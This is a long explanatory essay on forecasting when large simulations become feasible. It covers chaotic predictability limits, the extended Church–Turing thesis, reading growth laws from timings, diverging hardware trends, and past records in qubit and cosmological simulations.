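In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially with time. The exponent depends on the length of the forecast and need not depend on the number of parts in the system. According to Palmer, the MIT meteorologist Edward Lorenz noted in 1972 that errors in the position and strength of large weather systems double about every three days. At that rate, extending a forecast by three days to the same accuracy requires halving the starting error, and extending it by 30 days requires making that error about a thousand times smaller.

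Computers can supply the extra precision with little extra computation. Halving the error of a number takes one more binary digit, so forecasting 30 more days takes ten more digits. Multiplying two numbers by the method taught in schools takes work proportional to the square of the number of digits. The computation therefore grows only polynomially with the length of the forecast, even though the required precision grows exponentially.

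Measuring the starting state is the costly part. Faster processors don't make a thermometer a thousand times more accurate, and better thermometers would not be enough anyway. Lorenz pointed out in a 1960s paper that thunderstorms may pass unnoticed between observing stations however accurate the instruments are, and that at the time entire hurricanes could do so over the oceans. Halving the distance between stations on the ground takes four times as many stations, and halving the vertical spacing as well takes eight times as many measurements. Predicting the skill of weather forecasts from computing power would therefore use the wrong hardware trend, as would predicting Lanier's indexing times from processor speed when the disk interface was the limit.

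Researchers estimate the doubling time by starting a model twice from slightly different states and measuring how quickly the results diverge. Lorenz (1975) noted that the theory of chaos implies that predictability is eventually lost but does not give the rate, and that the first estimates of the rate came from very simple atmospheric models.

Many questions can be answered without an accurate starting state. According to Palmer, forecasters commonly run a model about 50 times from slightly different states and estimate the probability of rain from the spread of results. This takes about 50 times as much computation as a single run, whatever the number of cells. Averages over large regions and long periods can also be predicted further ahead than daily weather. ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, reported skill about 27 days ahead for the Madden–Julian oscillation, a slow pattern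 of tropical rainfall, and months ahead for the sea temperatures linked to El Niño. Similarly, a simulated chaotic system can behave typically without following the course the original would have taken.

### Lorenz's finite limit

In the cases considered so far, a small enough starting error allows a forecast of any length. This is true of the simple chaotic model that Lorenz published in 1963, which has only three variables. But Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that in some fluids, two states that differ by a small error will, within a finite time, become as different as two states picked at random. Reducing the error cannot lengthen that time.

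Palmer explains the argument with a model that forecasts low-pressure systems seven days ahead. He assumes perfect observations, so the only error comes from treating the air in each cell as uniform. Halving the cell size confines the error to smaller eddies, but errors in smaller eddies grow faster. If they grow twice as fast with each halving, the first halving adds only 3.5 days to the forecast, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total approaches 14 days but never reaches it.

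The table combines Palmer's illustration with the 16-fold cost of halving a grid.

| Cell size | Forecast range | Cost relative to today | Doublings of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 7 days | 1 | 0 |
| 5 km | 10.5 days | 16 | 4 |
| 2.5 km | 12.25 days | 256 | 8 |
| 1.25 km | 13.1 days | 4,096 | 12 |
| 0.625 km | 13.6 days | 65,536 | 16 |

Each row requires four more doublings of computing power and gains half as much time as the row before. On these assumptions, a 15-day forecast is impossible, however long the hardware trend continues. The reachable size therefore has a limit for this question, which is a worse result than an exponential cost.

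The 14-day limit depends on how quickly errors speed up at smaller scales. ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017) relates this to how a flow's energy is distributed among eddies of different sizes. The energy falls off as some power p of the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller eddies, and the total time is finite if p is less than 3. In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, p is 5/3. By the same relation, each halving of scale then shortens the error-growth time to about 63 per cent of its previous value, compared with Palmer's 50 per cent, and his seven-day forecast would have a limit of about 19 days. At p = 3, every halving adds the same amount of time, so the forecast range has no limit. But the cost is multiplied by 16 each time the forecast is extended by that amount, so it grows exponentially with the forecast's length.

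This difference affects how far the 1969 result can be trusted. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion* reports the main objection, that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a spectrum with p = 5/3. Snyder (2004), in *On the predictability of flows with many scales*, notes that models of turbulence suggest a built-in limit in three dimensions but not in two. Palmer adds that nobody knows whether the limit follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. The evidence from idealised simulations and operational forecasts that he and two colleagues present in *The real butterfly effect* (2014) supports a more modest claim, that the effect appears intermittently, for errors that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the scales at which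 viscosity smooths out the flow.

Large-scale errors may spoil a forecast before errors in the smallest eddies do. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms in which the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that such errors often limit forecasts of weather on scales between 10 and 1,000 kilometres. In those cases, better measurements of the large-scale flow would help more than a finer grid.

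### The extended Church–Turing thesis

The LessWrong optimist's claim that growth like the factorial's never arises in nature is close to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a well-known hypothesis in computer science. The original thesis, as commonly interpreted, is that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can compute anything that a physical device can, however long it takes. The extended thesis adds a limit on the time. *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?* (2012) defines it as the claim that a Turing machine that can make random choices can imitate any reasonable model of computation with at most polynomial overhead, so that T steps in that model take at most p(T) steps on the Turing machine, for some polynomial p. *Computing over the Reals* puts the thesis in physical terms, as the claim that any physical system is roughly as efficient as a Turing machine.

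If the thesis holds for the brain, the number of steps needed to simulate one can't grow exponentially. But the thesis doesn't specify which polynomial the growth follows. If a natural process takes 10^20 steps, a computer would need 10^40 steps to simulate it with quadratic overhead and 10^60 with cubic overhead. The optimist could use the thesis to reject factorial growth, but not to defend linear growth or a particular date.

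Someone might try to refute the thesis by finding a natural process that solves hard problems quickly, and soap bubbles are a popular candidate. According to folklore, a soap film between two glass plates quickly forms the shortest network of lines connecting the pegs between them. Finding such a network is at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems. Aaronson tested the claim with three to seven pegs. With three or four, the film usually formed the shortest network, but it did worse with more. Dipping the same pegs again could produce a different network, and some films took around ten seconds to settle even with four or five pegs. A film can get stuck in an arrangement that no small change would shorten, even though a shorter network exists.

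Other proposals need exponentially much of a resource that their inventors did not count. An astronaut could leave a computer running on Earth, travel at nearly the speed of light, and return after a short time on board to find the answer ready. Aaronson points out that the astronaut would need exponentially much energy to gain exponentially much computing time this way. A machine that performed each step in half the time of the last would complete fewer than 150 steps before a step became shorter than the Planck time, below which physicists think that ordinary ideas of time no longer apply. A machine that computes with unlimited precision would have to store more information than physics appears to allow in a finite region. Aaronson proposes treating the hardness of NP-complete problems as a principle of physics, comparable to the ban on faster-than-light signals.

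Quantum computers are a more serious exception to the extended thesis. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method for factoring large numbers in polynomial time on a quantum computer, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, Aaronson's doctoral dissertation, explains that either the extended thesis is false, or quantum mechanics needs modification, or ordinary computers can also factor numbers in polynomial time. Most specialists accept that the thesis is false in its original form, so the optimist's claim fails for quantum systems.

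Some searches still take exponentially many steps on a quantum computer, though. The computer can hold amplitudes for all 2^n candidate answers, but a measurement reveals only one candidate. If the computer can only try candidates and has no structure to exploit, it needs about 2^(n/2) steps, as Aaronson explains. For the 100 switches, that reduces the search from 2^100 steps to about 2^50.

Physicists have therefore adopted a narrower version of the thesis. *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems* (2026) states that no physical procedure can decide an NP-complete problem in a polynomial number of steps, and that a theory that would allow one is implausible for that reason. This version is compatible with quantum computing. It doesn't support the optimist's case, because it limits what physical systems can compute without limiting how much computation an ordinary computer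 needs to simulate them.

### Reading a growth law from timings

A forecaster who can run the program can also find the growth law by timing it at several sizes, each twice the last. Suppose two programs both take one second for 10 parts and four seconds for 20.

| Parts | Program with quadratic cost | Program with exponential cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 1 second |
| 20 | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
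| 40 | 16 seconds | 64 seconds |
| 80 | 64 seconds | 4.6 hours |

If the time grows polynomially, each doubling of the size multiplies it by the same factor, here four. The power is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, so a factor of four means the time grows as the square of the size, and a factor of eight means it grows as the cube. If the time grows exponentially, the factor increases with each doubling, here from 4 to 16 to 256. Distinguishing the two requires accurate timings for at least three sizes, and a fourth provides a check. Polynomial timings form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, while exponential timings form one when only the time axis is logarithmic.

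The sizes must cover a wide range. Suppose someone times the exponential program at 20, 22, 24 and 26 parts. A power law with power 3.17 matches the first and last timings exactly and misses the middle two by less than 3 per cent, which is within the ordinary variation between runs. At 200 parts, the power law predicts a run about 1,500 times as long as the one with 20 parts, but the true factor is about 69 billion.

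The reason, according to Hayes (1995), is that an exponential function always overtakes a polynomial eventually, but the crossover can come at any size. For example, 2^n is smaller than n^10 for every whole number from 2 to 58. Measurements in that range would make the exponential program look better.

Aaronson describes a quantum method for hard search problems, invented by Edward Farhi and colleagues, who presented numerical evidence that its running time grew polynomially. They were simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one, so their problems had at most 20 variables, and most computer scientists were wary of drawing conclusions from such small cases. Farhi replied that if the measured times had been exponential, nobody would have suggested that they would eventually turn polynomial. Other researchers later constructed problems on which a standard form of the method provably takes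 exponential time. The original tests used random problems of a different kind, so even accurate timings would have described only that kind.

Timings at small sizes can also suggest too low a power for a polynomial. In a program like Bagla and Padmanabhan's, suppose that moving one particle takes as long as 1,000 units of the force calculation, so that the total time is proportional to 1,000n + n². Going from 10 particles to 20 multiplies the time by 2.02, which looks linear, but going from 10,000 to 20,000 multiplies it by 3.8, close to the factor of 4 expected from the quadratic term that dominates in large simulations. Timing the two parts of the program separately reveals the quadratic growth at much smaller sizes. Memory can cause the opposite error, because a program can slow down abruptly when its data no longer fit in the fastest memory, and a forecaster may mistake the jump for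 a higher power.

A forecaster needs the constants in a growth law as well as its general form. Aaronson considers the possibility that a hard problem takes 1.000000001^n steps, which is exponential but doubles only once for about every 700 million parts added, or n^10,000 steps, which is polynomial but far too many to carry out. He regards "exponential" and "polynomial" as shorthand for statements about particular sizes and times, such as whether any procedure can solve a problem with 10^8 parts within 10^80 seconds. A forecaster needs a statement of that form for the target size, which is usually far larger than anything that can be timed. Timing smaller systems can reveal a factor that the count of operations missed, and the count gives a reason to expect the measured trend to continue beyond the largest test.

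## Choosing the hardware trend

The formulas for turning a growth law into a date contain one doubling time, T, but "computing power" can mean several quantities that double at different rates. For decades, Moore's law described density, speed and price fairly well, because smaller components also switched faster and cost less. Those trends have since diverged, so a forecaster who writes "computing doubles every two years" has to say which one they mean.

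### Four trends

For a buyer with a fixed budget, the relevant trend is in operations per second per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that for AI chips this figure rose by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. In the worked example with linear cost, where a simulation has to grow from 1,000 parts to a million, that range alone puts the date between 14 and 23 years away.

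Growth was uneven. In the 18 months to mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only 6 per cent a year, which implies a doubling time of 12 years. Then Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market, and performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. Comparing chips over a longer period smooths out this variation. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. That is 37 times the performance per dollar in nine years, which again gives a doubling time of about 1.7 years. These are peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs often run much slower.

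The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, a test called HPL. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which the speed of the top machine grew 1.45-fold a year from 1994 to 2023. Progress has been slower lately. The November 2026 list (TOP500, 2026) still has China's LineShine in first place, at 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second. That is only 22 per cent faster than El Capitan, an American machine that took the lead in November 2024, whereas at the older rate the record would have doubled in those two years.

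The performance of AI supercomputers has grown much faster, by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2025. Pilz and colleagues measured this growth in operations on 16-bit numbers, which hold only about three significant digits. That is often enough precision for training an AI model but often too little for simulating a physical system, so a climate modeller can't simply use the AI trend.

Memory has improved more slowly than speed, both in capacity (how much data a chip can hold) and in bandwidth (how fast data move between the memory and the circuits that calculate). In a sample of 47 AI chips used between 2010 and 2023, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that capacity doubled every 4 years and bandwidth every 4.1, while speed doubled every 2.3. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that over 20 years, the peak speed of server hardware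 grew about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold, and the bandwidth of the links between chips 30-fold. The gap has been narrower in recent chips. From Nvidia's A100 to its B200, peak speed rose about sevenfold (2.8 doublings) and memory bandwidth about fourfold (two doublings), according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

The gap also shows up in supercomputer rankings. On the HPL test, LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020. On HPCG, a test whose data movement is closer to that of many real applications, TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) puts LineShine at only 1.4 times Fugaku's speed. Programs that resemble HPCG have therefore gained about half a doubling in speed in six years.

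Single processors have gained the least. Their clock rate, the number of basic cycles per second, rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, doubling roughly every 2.2 years. This steady doubling ended when chips became too hot. According to Markov's 2014 review, *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. The main processors in the ten fastest machines of 2026 run at between 1.55 gigahertz, in LineShine, and 3.1 gigahertz. Clock rate understates the progress somewhat, because designers have found ways to do more in each cycle.

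| Resource | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar, AI chips | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers (16-bit) | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Speed of the top TOP500 machine (64-bit) | 1.45-fold | 1.9 years | 1994–2023 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Memory capacity per AI chip | 1.19-fold | 4 years | 2010–2023 | Epoch AI |
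| Memory bandwidth per AI chip | 1.18-fold | 4.1 years | 2010–2023 | Epoch AI |
| Clock rate of a processor | about 1 | none | since 2004 | Markov; TOP500 |

### Better chips and bigger budgets

The fastest trend in the table is also the one that depends most on money. Pilz and colleagues divide the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the speed of AI supercomputers into a 1.6-fold increase in the number of chips and a 1.6-fold increase in the speed of each. This split doesn't separate progress from spending, because the faster chips also cost more and use more electricity. Total hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year, so each dollar bought about 1.3 times as much speed as the year before. Counted in doublings, about 70 per cent of the growth came from spending more. Power use rose 2.0-fold a year, and operations per watt rose 1.34-fold.

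If budgets stopped growing, these figures imply that the doubling time would lengthen from nine months to about two and a half years. A forecast that needs ten doublings would then move from 7.5 years away to 25, or to 17 using Epoch AI's more recent price figures. The contrast is similar for the market as a whole. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while computing power per dollar is growing 1.49-fold.

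Spending and power use can't keep growing this fast for long. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors supply. They think the chips and the money can probably be found and expect electricity to be the main constraint, though companies could spread the work over several sites. If power use then doubled every year for nine more years, it would reach about 4,600 gigawatts, more than the roughly 3,500 that all the world's power stations now average. This part of the trend therefore has to end before 2040, even if chip design keeps improving.

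The trend has not ended yet. The largest machine in the data, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips in March 2025, most of them Nvidia H100s. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. That is about 7.5-fold growth in 20 months, compared with the 4.6-fold growth the trend would have given, although a single site is weak evidence.

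The LineShine record is a small example of gaining speed by using more electricity. LineShine is 22 per cent faster than El Capitan but draws 42 per cent more power, at 42.2 megawatts against 29.7. Buying more hardware can also lead to shortages, as happened with memory. Epoch AI reports that the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year, far faster than the bandwidth of any one chip. But demand for the memory used in these chips outgrew supply, and its price jumped in early 2026.

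The right hardware trend also depends on who will pay for the simulation. Between 2019 and 2025, the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year for those owned by companies and 1.9-fold for those owned by governments and universities. Only 27 of the systems on the November 2026 Top500 list were new, the fewest ever. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the list's organisers blame AI companies for buying up memory and other components. The organisers see no slowdown in the technology, but the computing power available to a university physicist still grows more slowly.

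### Larger systems and longer runs

Bigger budgets mostly buy more processors, which don't help with some simulations. In a single-run simulation, each time step starts from the result of the previous one, so a program can't begin step 1,000 until it has finished step 999. Within a step, the program can divide the system's parts among many processors. If the system and the number of processors both double, each processor still handles the same number of parts, and the run takes about as long as before. But doubling the simulated period doubles the number of steps, and extra processors can't run half of them at the same time as the other half.

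Molecular simulation is the standard example. Atoms vibrate so fast that the program has to advance in steps of about 10^−15 seconds, so following a protein for one millisecond takes 10^12 steps. If each step takes a millisecond to compute, the run lasts about 32 years. To finish within a month, the machine must complete each step in 2.6 microseconds, or about 8,000 cycles of a 3-gigahertz processor.

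Adding processors shortens each step at first, because each processor has fewer atoms to handle, but eventually the processors spend most of their time exchanging atom positions. Light takes about 100 nanoseconds to cross a machine room 30 metres wide. If every step has to wait for one message across the room, simulating the millisecond takes at least 28 hours, and simulating a full second of the protein's motion takes more than three years, no matter how many processors the room contains. More compact machines and purpose-built chips both help. Markov cites a 100-fold gain for biomolecular simulation from specialised circuits, which equals almost seven doublings, but a laboratory can make the switch only once.

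Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, described a related limit in 1967. Suppose a fraction s of a program's work has to run in sequence and the rest divides evenly among N processors. Amdahl's law gives the speed relative to a single processor:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5 per cent of a program's work is sequential, the program runs 19.6 times as fast on 1,000 processors as on one, and an unlimited number would make it 20 times as fast. Going from 1,000 processors to 2,000 counts as a doubling in a hardware trend, but it makes this program only about 1 per cent faster.

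Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, later pointed out that people with larger machines usually take on larger problems. If the parallel part of the same program grows 1,000-fold and the sequential part stays the same, 1,000 processors can do about 950 times as much work in the original time.

Refining a weather model requires both more total computing power and faster individual time steps. Extra processors can share the additional cells but not the additional time steps. Refining Palmer's grid from 10 kilometres to 1 takes ten times as many steps. If a forecasting centre already uses as many processors as can speed up its model, a run that now takes one hour will take at least ten, unless the individual steps get faster. The earlier estimate of 27 years counted only total computing power.

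### The resource that runs out first

A simulation becomes possible when the last of its requirements is met. The forecaster should therefore work out a date for each resource, using that resource's own doubling time, and take the latest.

Suppose a research group will always have the same number of chips, and its current simulation fills their memory and takes as long as the group can tolerate. The group wants 64 times as many cells, which is six doublings. If operations and memory both grow linearly with the number of cells, Epoch AI's doubling times for chip speed (2.3 years) and memory capacity (4 years) give the first row below.

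| Situation | Operations suffice after | Memory suffices after | Simulation possible after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear operations, memory full today | 14 years | 24 years | 24 years |
| Linear operations, memory one-eighth full today | 14 years | 12 years | 14 years |
| Quadratic operations, memory full today | 28 years | 24 years | 28 years |

In the first row, a forecast based on operations alone is ten years too early. The other two rows show that the slower trend does not always determine the date. In the second row, spare memory today covers three doublings, and in the third, the all-pairs calculation needs so many operations that speed is again the limiting factor. Exact simulation of qubits is a more extreme version of the first row, because the memory required doubles with every added qubit.

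Programmers can sometimes reduce a program's memory use by having it do more computation. Gholami and colleagues describe a method for training neural networks that discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed, which cuts memory use up to fivefold but requires 20 per cent more computation. If the same were possible for the group's simulation, the wait in the first row would fall from 24 years to about 15, and memory and operations would become sufficient at nearly the same time.

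Memory bandwidth can limit speed even when all the data fit in memory. Gholami and colleagues ran two language models of nearly the same size on the same processor: BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once, and GPT-2, which generates one word or word fragment at a time. Both needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because the processor had to fetch the model's stored numbers from memory again for each new piece of text and did little arithmetic with them each time. An estimate based on operation counts would have predicted about equal times.

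The group could also get around the memory limit by buying more chips, in which case the relevant trend is memory per dollar. But the chips would then have to exchange data over the links between them, which improved even more slowly than memory did in the 20-year record.

### How many doublings are left

Markov's review lists dozens of limits on computing, from the wavelength of the light used to print chips to the speed of light, but does not estimate how many doublings remain. Two of these limits allow a rough estimate of that number.

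One limit is the spacing of atoms. Markov puts the maximum density at about one device per nanometre, or 10^12 per square millimetre. If a leading chip today has around 200 million transistors per square millimetre, the number can grow 5,000-fold. That is about 12 doublings, which would take about 24 years at Moore's two-year pace. Stacking transistors in layers would make room for more, but the inner layers are hard to cool.

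The other is energy. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.85 × 10^−21 joules, a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. KAIROS, a French machine that TOP500 ranks as the most energy-efficient, uses about 1.4 × 10^−11 joules per operation, nearly five billion times as much. But a single 64-bit operation erases many bits. If it erases 10,000, a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, efficiency can double only about 19 more times before reaching the limit, which would take about 45 years at the 1.34-fold yearly gain.

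Both counts are probably too high. Markov notes that conventional chips lose 30 to 60 per cent of their energy in wires and the circuits that boost signals along them, and better transistors do not remove that loss. Circuits that never erase information could in principle get below Landauer's limit, and researchers have demonstrated some at temperatures close to absolute zero, but they apparently don't scale to useful sizes. Even if all 12 to 19 doublings happen, they are enough for the million-part simulation only if the computation required grows linearly with the system's size. If it grows quadratically or cubically, the simulation would require bigger budgets as well as better chips.

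People who argue about whether Moore's law is dead are often talking about different rows of the table above. Growth in the speed of a single processor slowed in 2004, but operations per dollar were still doubling every 1.7 years in the latest data. People also disagree about whether engineers will keep finding substitutes when one way of improving chips stops working, and there is evidence for both sides. A standard optics formula implies that the lasers chipmakers used could not print features smaller than about 70 nanometres, yet manufacturers reached 14 nanometres with the same lasers by distorting the printing masks to compensate for the blur. But an industry roadmap predicted 10-gigahertz processors for a generation of chips that ended up at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

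Some of the substitutes that have kept the trend going can't be repeated many times. Epoch AI estimated that moving from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit ones, on circuits designed for multiplying matrices, made AI chips about ten times as fast. At the ordinary pace of improvement, that would have taken nearly eight years. But the length of a 16-bit number can be halved only four more times before a single bit is left, and most simulations would become useless well before that. A forecast that needs three or four more doublings hardly depends on who is right about how long the trend can last, but one that needs 15 depends on inventions that nobody has made yet.

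## Checking the method against past records

In several fields, researchers have run the same kind of simulation at ever larger sizes for decades. A forecaster can test the method by applying the formulas to an early record and comparing the answer with what happened. The computation required grows exponentially with size for exact simulations of quantum computers, nearly linearly for simulations of the universe's large-scale structure, and as a steep polynomial for simulations of turbulence.

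### Qubits: one more per doubling

An exact description of n qubits takes 2^n amplitudes, so memory limits these simulations before speed does. The clearest record comes from physicists connected with the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, who have used successive versions of one program since 2006. The program can simulate any sequence of quantum gates, the elementary operations on qubits. Programs that exploit the structure of particular circuits can handle more qubits, but how many more depends on the circuit.

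*Massive Parallel Quantum Computer Simulator* (De Raedt, Michielsen and colleagues, 2006) reported simulating 36 qubits with one terabyte of memory, when the state of the art was around 32. *Massively parallel quantum computer simulator, eleven years later* (De Raedt, Jin and colleagues, 2018) reported 48 qubits on two supercomputers, Japan's K computer and China's Sunway TaihuLight. *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues, November 2025) reported a record 50 qubits on Jülich's new machine, JUPITER. The table gives the limits at different levels of precision, counting a terabyte as 2^40 bytes.

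| Year | Bytes per amplitude | Memory for the amplitudes | Qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 16 | 1 terabyte | 36 |
| 2018 | 16 | 512 terabytes | 45 |
| 2018 | 2 | 512 terabytes | 48 |
| 2025 | 16 | 2,048 terabytes | 47 |
| 2025 | 8 | 2,048 terabytes | 48 |
| 2025 | 2 | 2,048 terabytes | 50 |

The growth law accounts for all 14 added qubits. Memory grew from 1 terabyte to 2,048, which is 11 doublings and adds 11 qubits. Storing each amplitude in 2 bytes instead of 16 lets the same memory hold eight times as many amplitudes, which adds the other three.

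Someone who knew this law in 2006 and expected memory to double every two years would have predicted 45 qubits for 2025. The program can now simulate 47 at the original precision. If the memory needed grew linearly with the number of qubits, the same hardware trend would have led to a forecast of about 26,000 qubits.

Dates are harder to predict than sizes. Nine of the 11 doublings of memory came by 2018, so the average doubling time rose from about 16 months before then to three and a half years since. Simulating 60 qubits takes ten more doublings, which would arrive around 2043 at the average pace since 2006, or around 2060 at the pace since 2018. Even the slowdown is uncertain, because the K computer was already running cosmological simulations in about 2012, and the 48-qubit record could probably have come several years earlier if the compressed program had existed.

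The compression stores each amplitude as a length and an angle, with one byte for each. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the program can record angles only in steps of about 1.4 degrees. It spreads the values for length between the smallest and largest lengths that occur, and adjusts this range during the run. The 2018 tests gave results accurate to about three digits, which was enough for every circuit the team tried. Some gates took three to four times as long because the program had to decode and re-encode the amplitudes.

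How much the lost precision matters depends on the circuit. In a 50-qubit test, the program added two 25-bit whole numbers using 1,001 gates and got every digit of the sum right. Other measurable properties of the same qubits should have been 0.50 and came out between 0.48 and 0.52. But in *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking*, Montanez-Barrera and Michielsen (2026) found that the compressed mode performed poorly on small versions of an optimisation problem. They used 8 bytes per amplitude instead, which limited them to 48 qubits on the same machine. The 50-qubit record therefore doesn't apply to every task, and De Raedt and colleagues admit it is hard to predict which circuits will lose accuracy.

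Programmers can't keep compressing for long either. Each amplitude is down to 16 bits, so further halving could add at most four qubits, and after that all growth has to come from more memory.

The Jülich group writes that its program overcomes the exponential growth in the computation required, which a forecaster could easily misread. The running time grows slowly because the group doubled the number of processors for every added qubit. A benchmark with 36 qubits took 116 seconds on one of JUPITER's processors, and one with 50 qubits took 340 seconds on 16,384 of them. Multiplying time by processors shows that the total work rose about 48,000-fold, or 15.5 doublings for 14 added qubits, which is slightly faster than 2^n.

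The program also requires the number of processors to be a power of two. JUPITER has about 24,000, so almost a third of them are idle during the largest run. Forecasters who expect reachable size to rise smoothly with a machine's total memory will therefore sometimes overestimate that size by one qubit.

### How gravity simulations escaped the quadratic cost

Simulations of cosmic structure track particles that each represent an enormous amount of dark matter, the invisible material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. Adding up the gravitational pull between every pair of particles, as in the example of the planets, takes work proportional to N squared, where N is their number. Cosmologists began to abandon this method in the early 1980s, according to *PKDGRAV3* (Potter, Stadel and Teyssier, 2016).

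One replacement is the tree code. The program divides space into cells and keeps subdividing them until each of the smallest holds only a few particles. To find the pull on one particle, it starts with the largest cells. If a cell is small compared with its distance from the particle, the program treats everything inside it as a single body, with a few correction terms (a multipole expansion) that describe how the matter is spread out. If the cell is too close for this to be accurate, the program repeats the test on the smaller cells inside it.

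The simulation can represent distant regions with a few large cells and needs individual particles only for the immediate surroundings. The number of calculations per particle grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of particles, N, so the total is proportional to N log N.

The fast multipole method removes the logarithm by also grouping the particles being pulled. A distant cluster of matter pulls on neighbouring particles almost equally, so calculating the pull separately for each one is wasteful. The program derives a formula for one cell's pull anywhere inside another cell, then uses it to calculate the pull on each particle there. The total amount of computation is proportional to N.

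Potter and colleagues used this method to follow two trillion particles from the early universe to the present in under 80 hours. Two trillion particles form 2 × 10^24 pairs. If, as a cautious guess, the grouped calculation takes as much work as a thousand pair calculations per particle, it still reduces the total work by a factor of a billion. Computing power would have to double 30 times to give the same gain, which would take 60 years at one doubling every two years.

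Approximating the forces introduces a small error in each one, which Potter and colleagues aimed to keep below 0.1 per cent. Such errors matter more in simulations of dense star clusters, because close encounters between individual stars change how the whole cluster evolves. Dehnen and Read (2011), in *N-body simulations of gravitational dynamics*, report that the programs used for clusters still added up the forces between every pair of particles. The largest cluster simulations had reached just over a million particles, while simulations of galaxies and cosmic structure had passed a billion.

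The star-cluster record is a good test of the formula for a quadratic cost. The Cambridge astronomer Sverre Aarseth simulated 100 particles in 1963. If computing power doubles every two years, the number of particles that can be simulated should double every four, reaching about 400,000 by 2011. The actual number was about 2.5 times that. Because the cost is quadratic, that gap equals between two and three extra doublings of computing power over 48 years.

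### Suto's fit and the cosmological record

The cosmologist Yasushi Suto collected the particle numbers in published high-resolution simulations and fitted a formula to them in 2003. In Suto, in *Simulations of Large-Scale Structure in the New Millennium*, the formula is:

N = 400 × 10^(0.215 × (year − 1975))

The record starts with a Japanese simulation of 400 particles in 1975. The number of particles then doubles about every 1.4 years, or grows tenfold about every 4.7 years. This is faster than Moore's law alone would allow if the computation needed grew linearly with the number of particles, partly because algorithms have improved.

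For 2025, Suto's formula gives about 22 trillion particles. *Reproducing Abell 2744 with the HyperMillennium Simulation* (2025) describes what appears to be the largest completed run, Hyper-Millennium, which has 4.2 trillion dark-matter particles. The forecast was therefore about five times too high. The formula gives 4.2 trillion particles for 2021, so after 22 years of extrapolation its date is about four years too early. Measured from the formula's value for 2003, the number of particles doubled every 1.7 years instead of every 1.4 years as the formula predicted.

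Growth was less steady than that average suggests. The two-trillion-particle run of 2016 was almost eight times larger than the formula predicted for that year, and the record then only about doubled over the next nine years. Potter and colleagues had also tested their program with eight trillion particles, nearly twice as many as Hyper-Millennium, and *HACC* (2014) had reported tests with more than 3.6 trillion. But such tests measure speed and do not follow the universe to the present day, so a forecaster should not mix them with completed runs.

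Computers kept improving after 2016. The 2016 program reached a peak speed of about 10 petaflop/s (10^16 operations a second). *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (Frontiere, Emberson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Frontier-E, a simulation on the American supercomputer Frontier, reached 513 petaflop/s. That is more than five doublings in nine years, although the comparison is rough because the two programs differ. If the computation needed grew in proportion to the number of particles, that number could have grown about 50-fold.

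Cosmologists used much of the increase in computing power to model more physics instead. Frontier-E has four trillion particles, but half of them represent gas, which can heat up, cool and form stars. Frontiere and colleagues say such simulations take 10 to 20 times as much computing as gravity-only runs, or more. One reason is that gas changes quickly in dense regions, where the program may take thousands of small time steps within each of its 625 main steps. Frontier-E was more than 15 times larger than any earlier simulation with gas, and *OpenCosmo* (2026) still describes it as the largest.

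If the team had used the same amount of computation to simulate gravity alone, it could have followed roughly 20 to 40 trillion particles, provided they fitted in memory. This range includes the forecast of 22 trillion. Suto's formula may therefore have predicted computing power fairly well and failed because researchers changed what they used that power for. Astronomers planning galaxy surveys needed trillions of particles, and once they had them, adding gas was more useful than adding particles.

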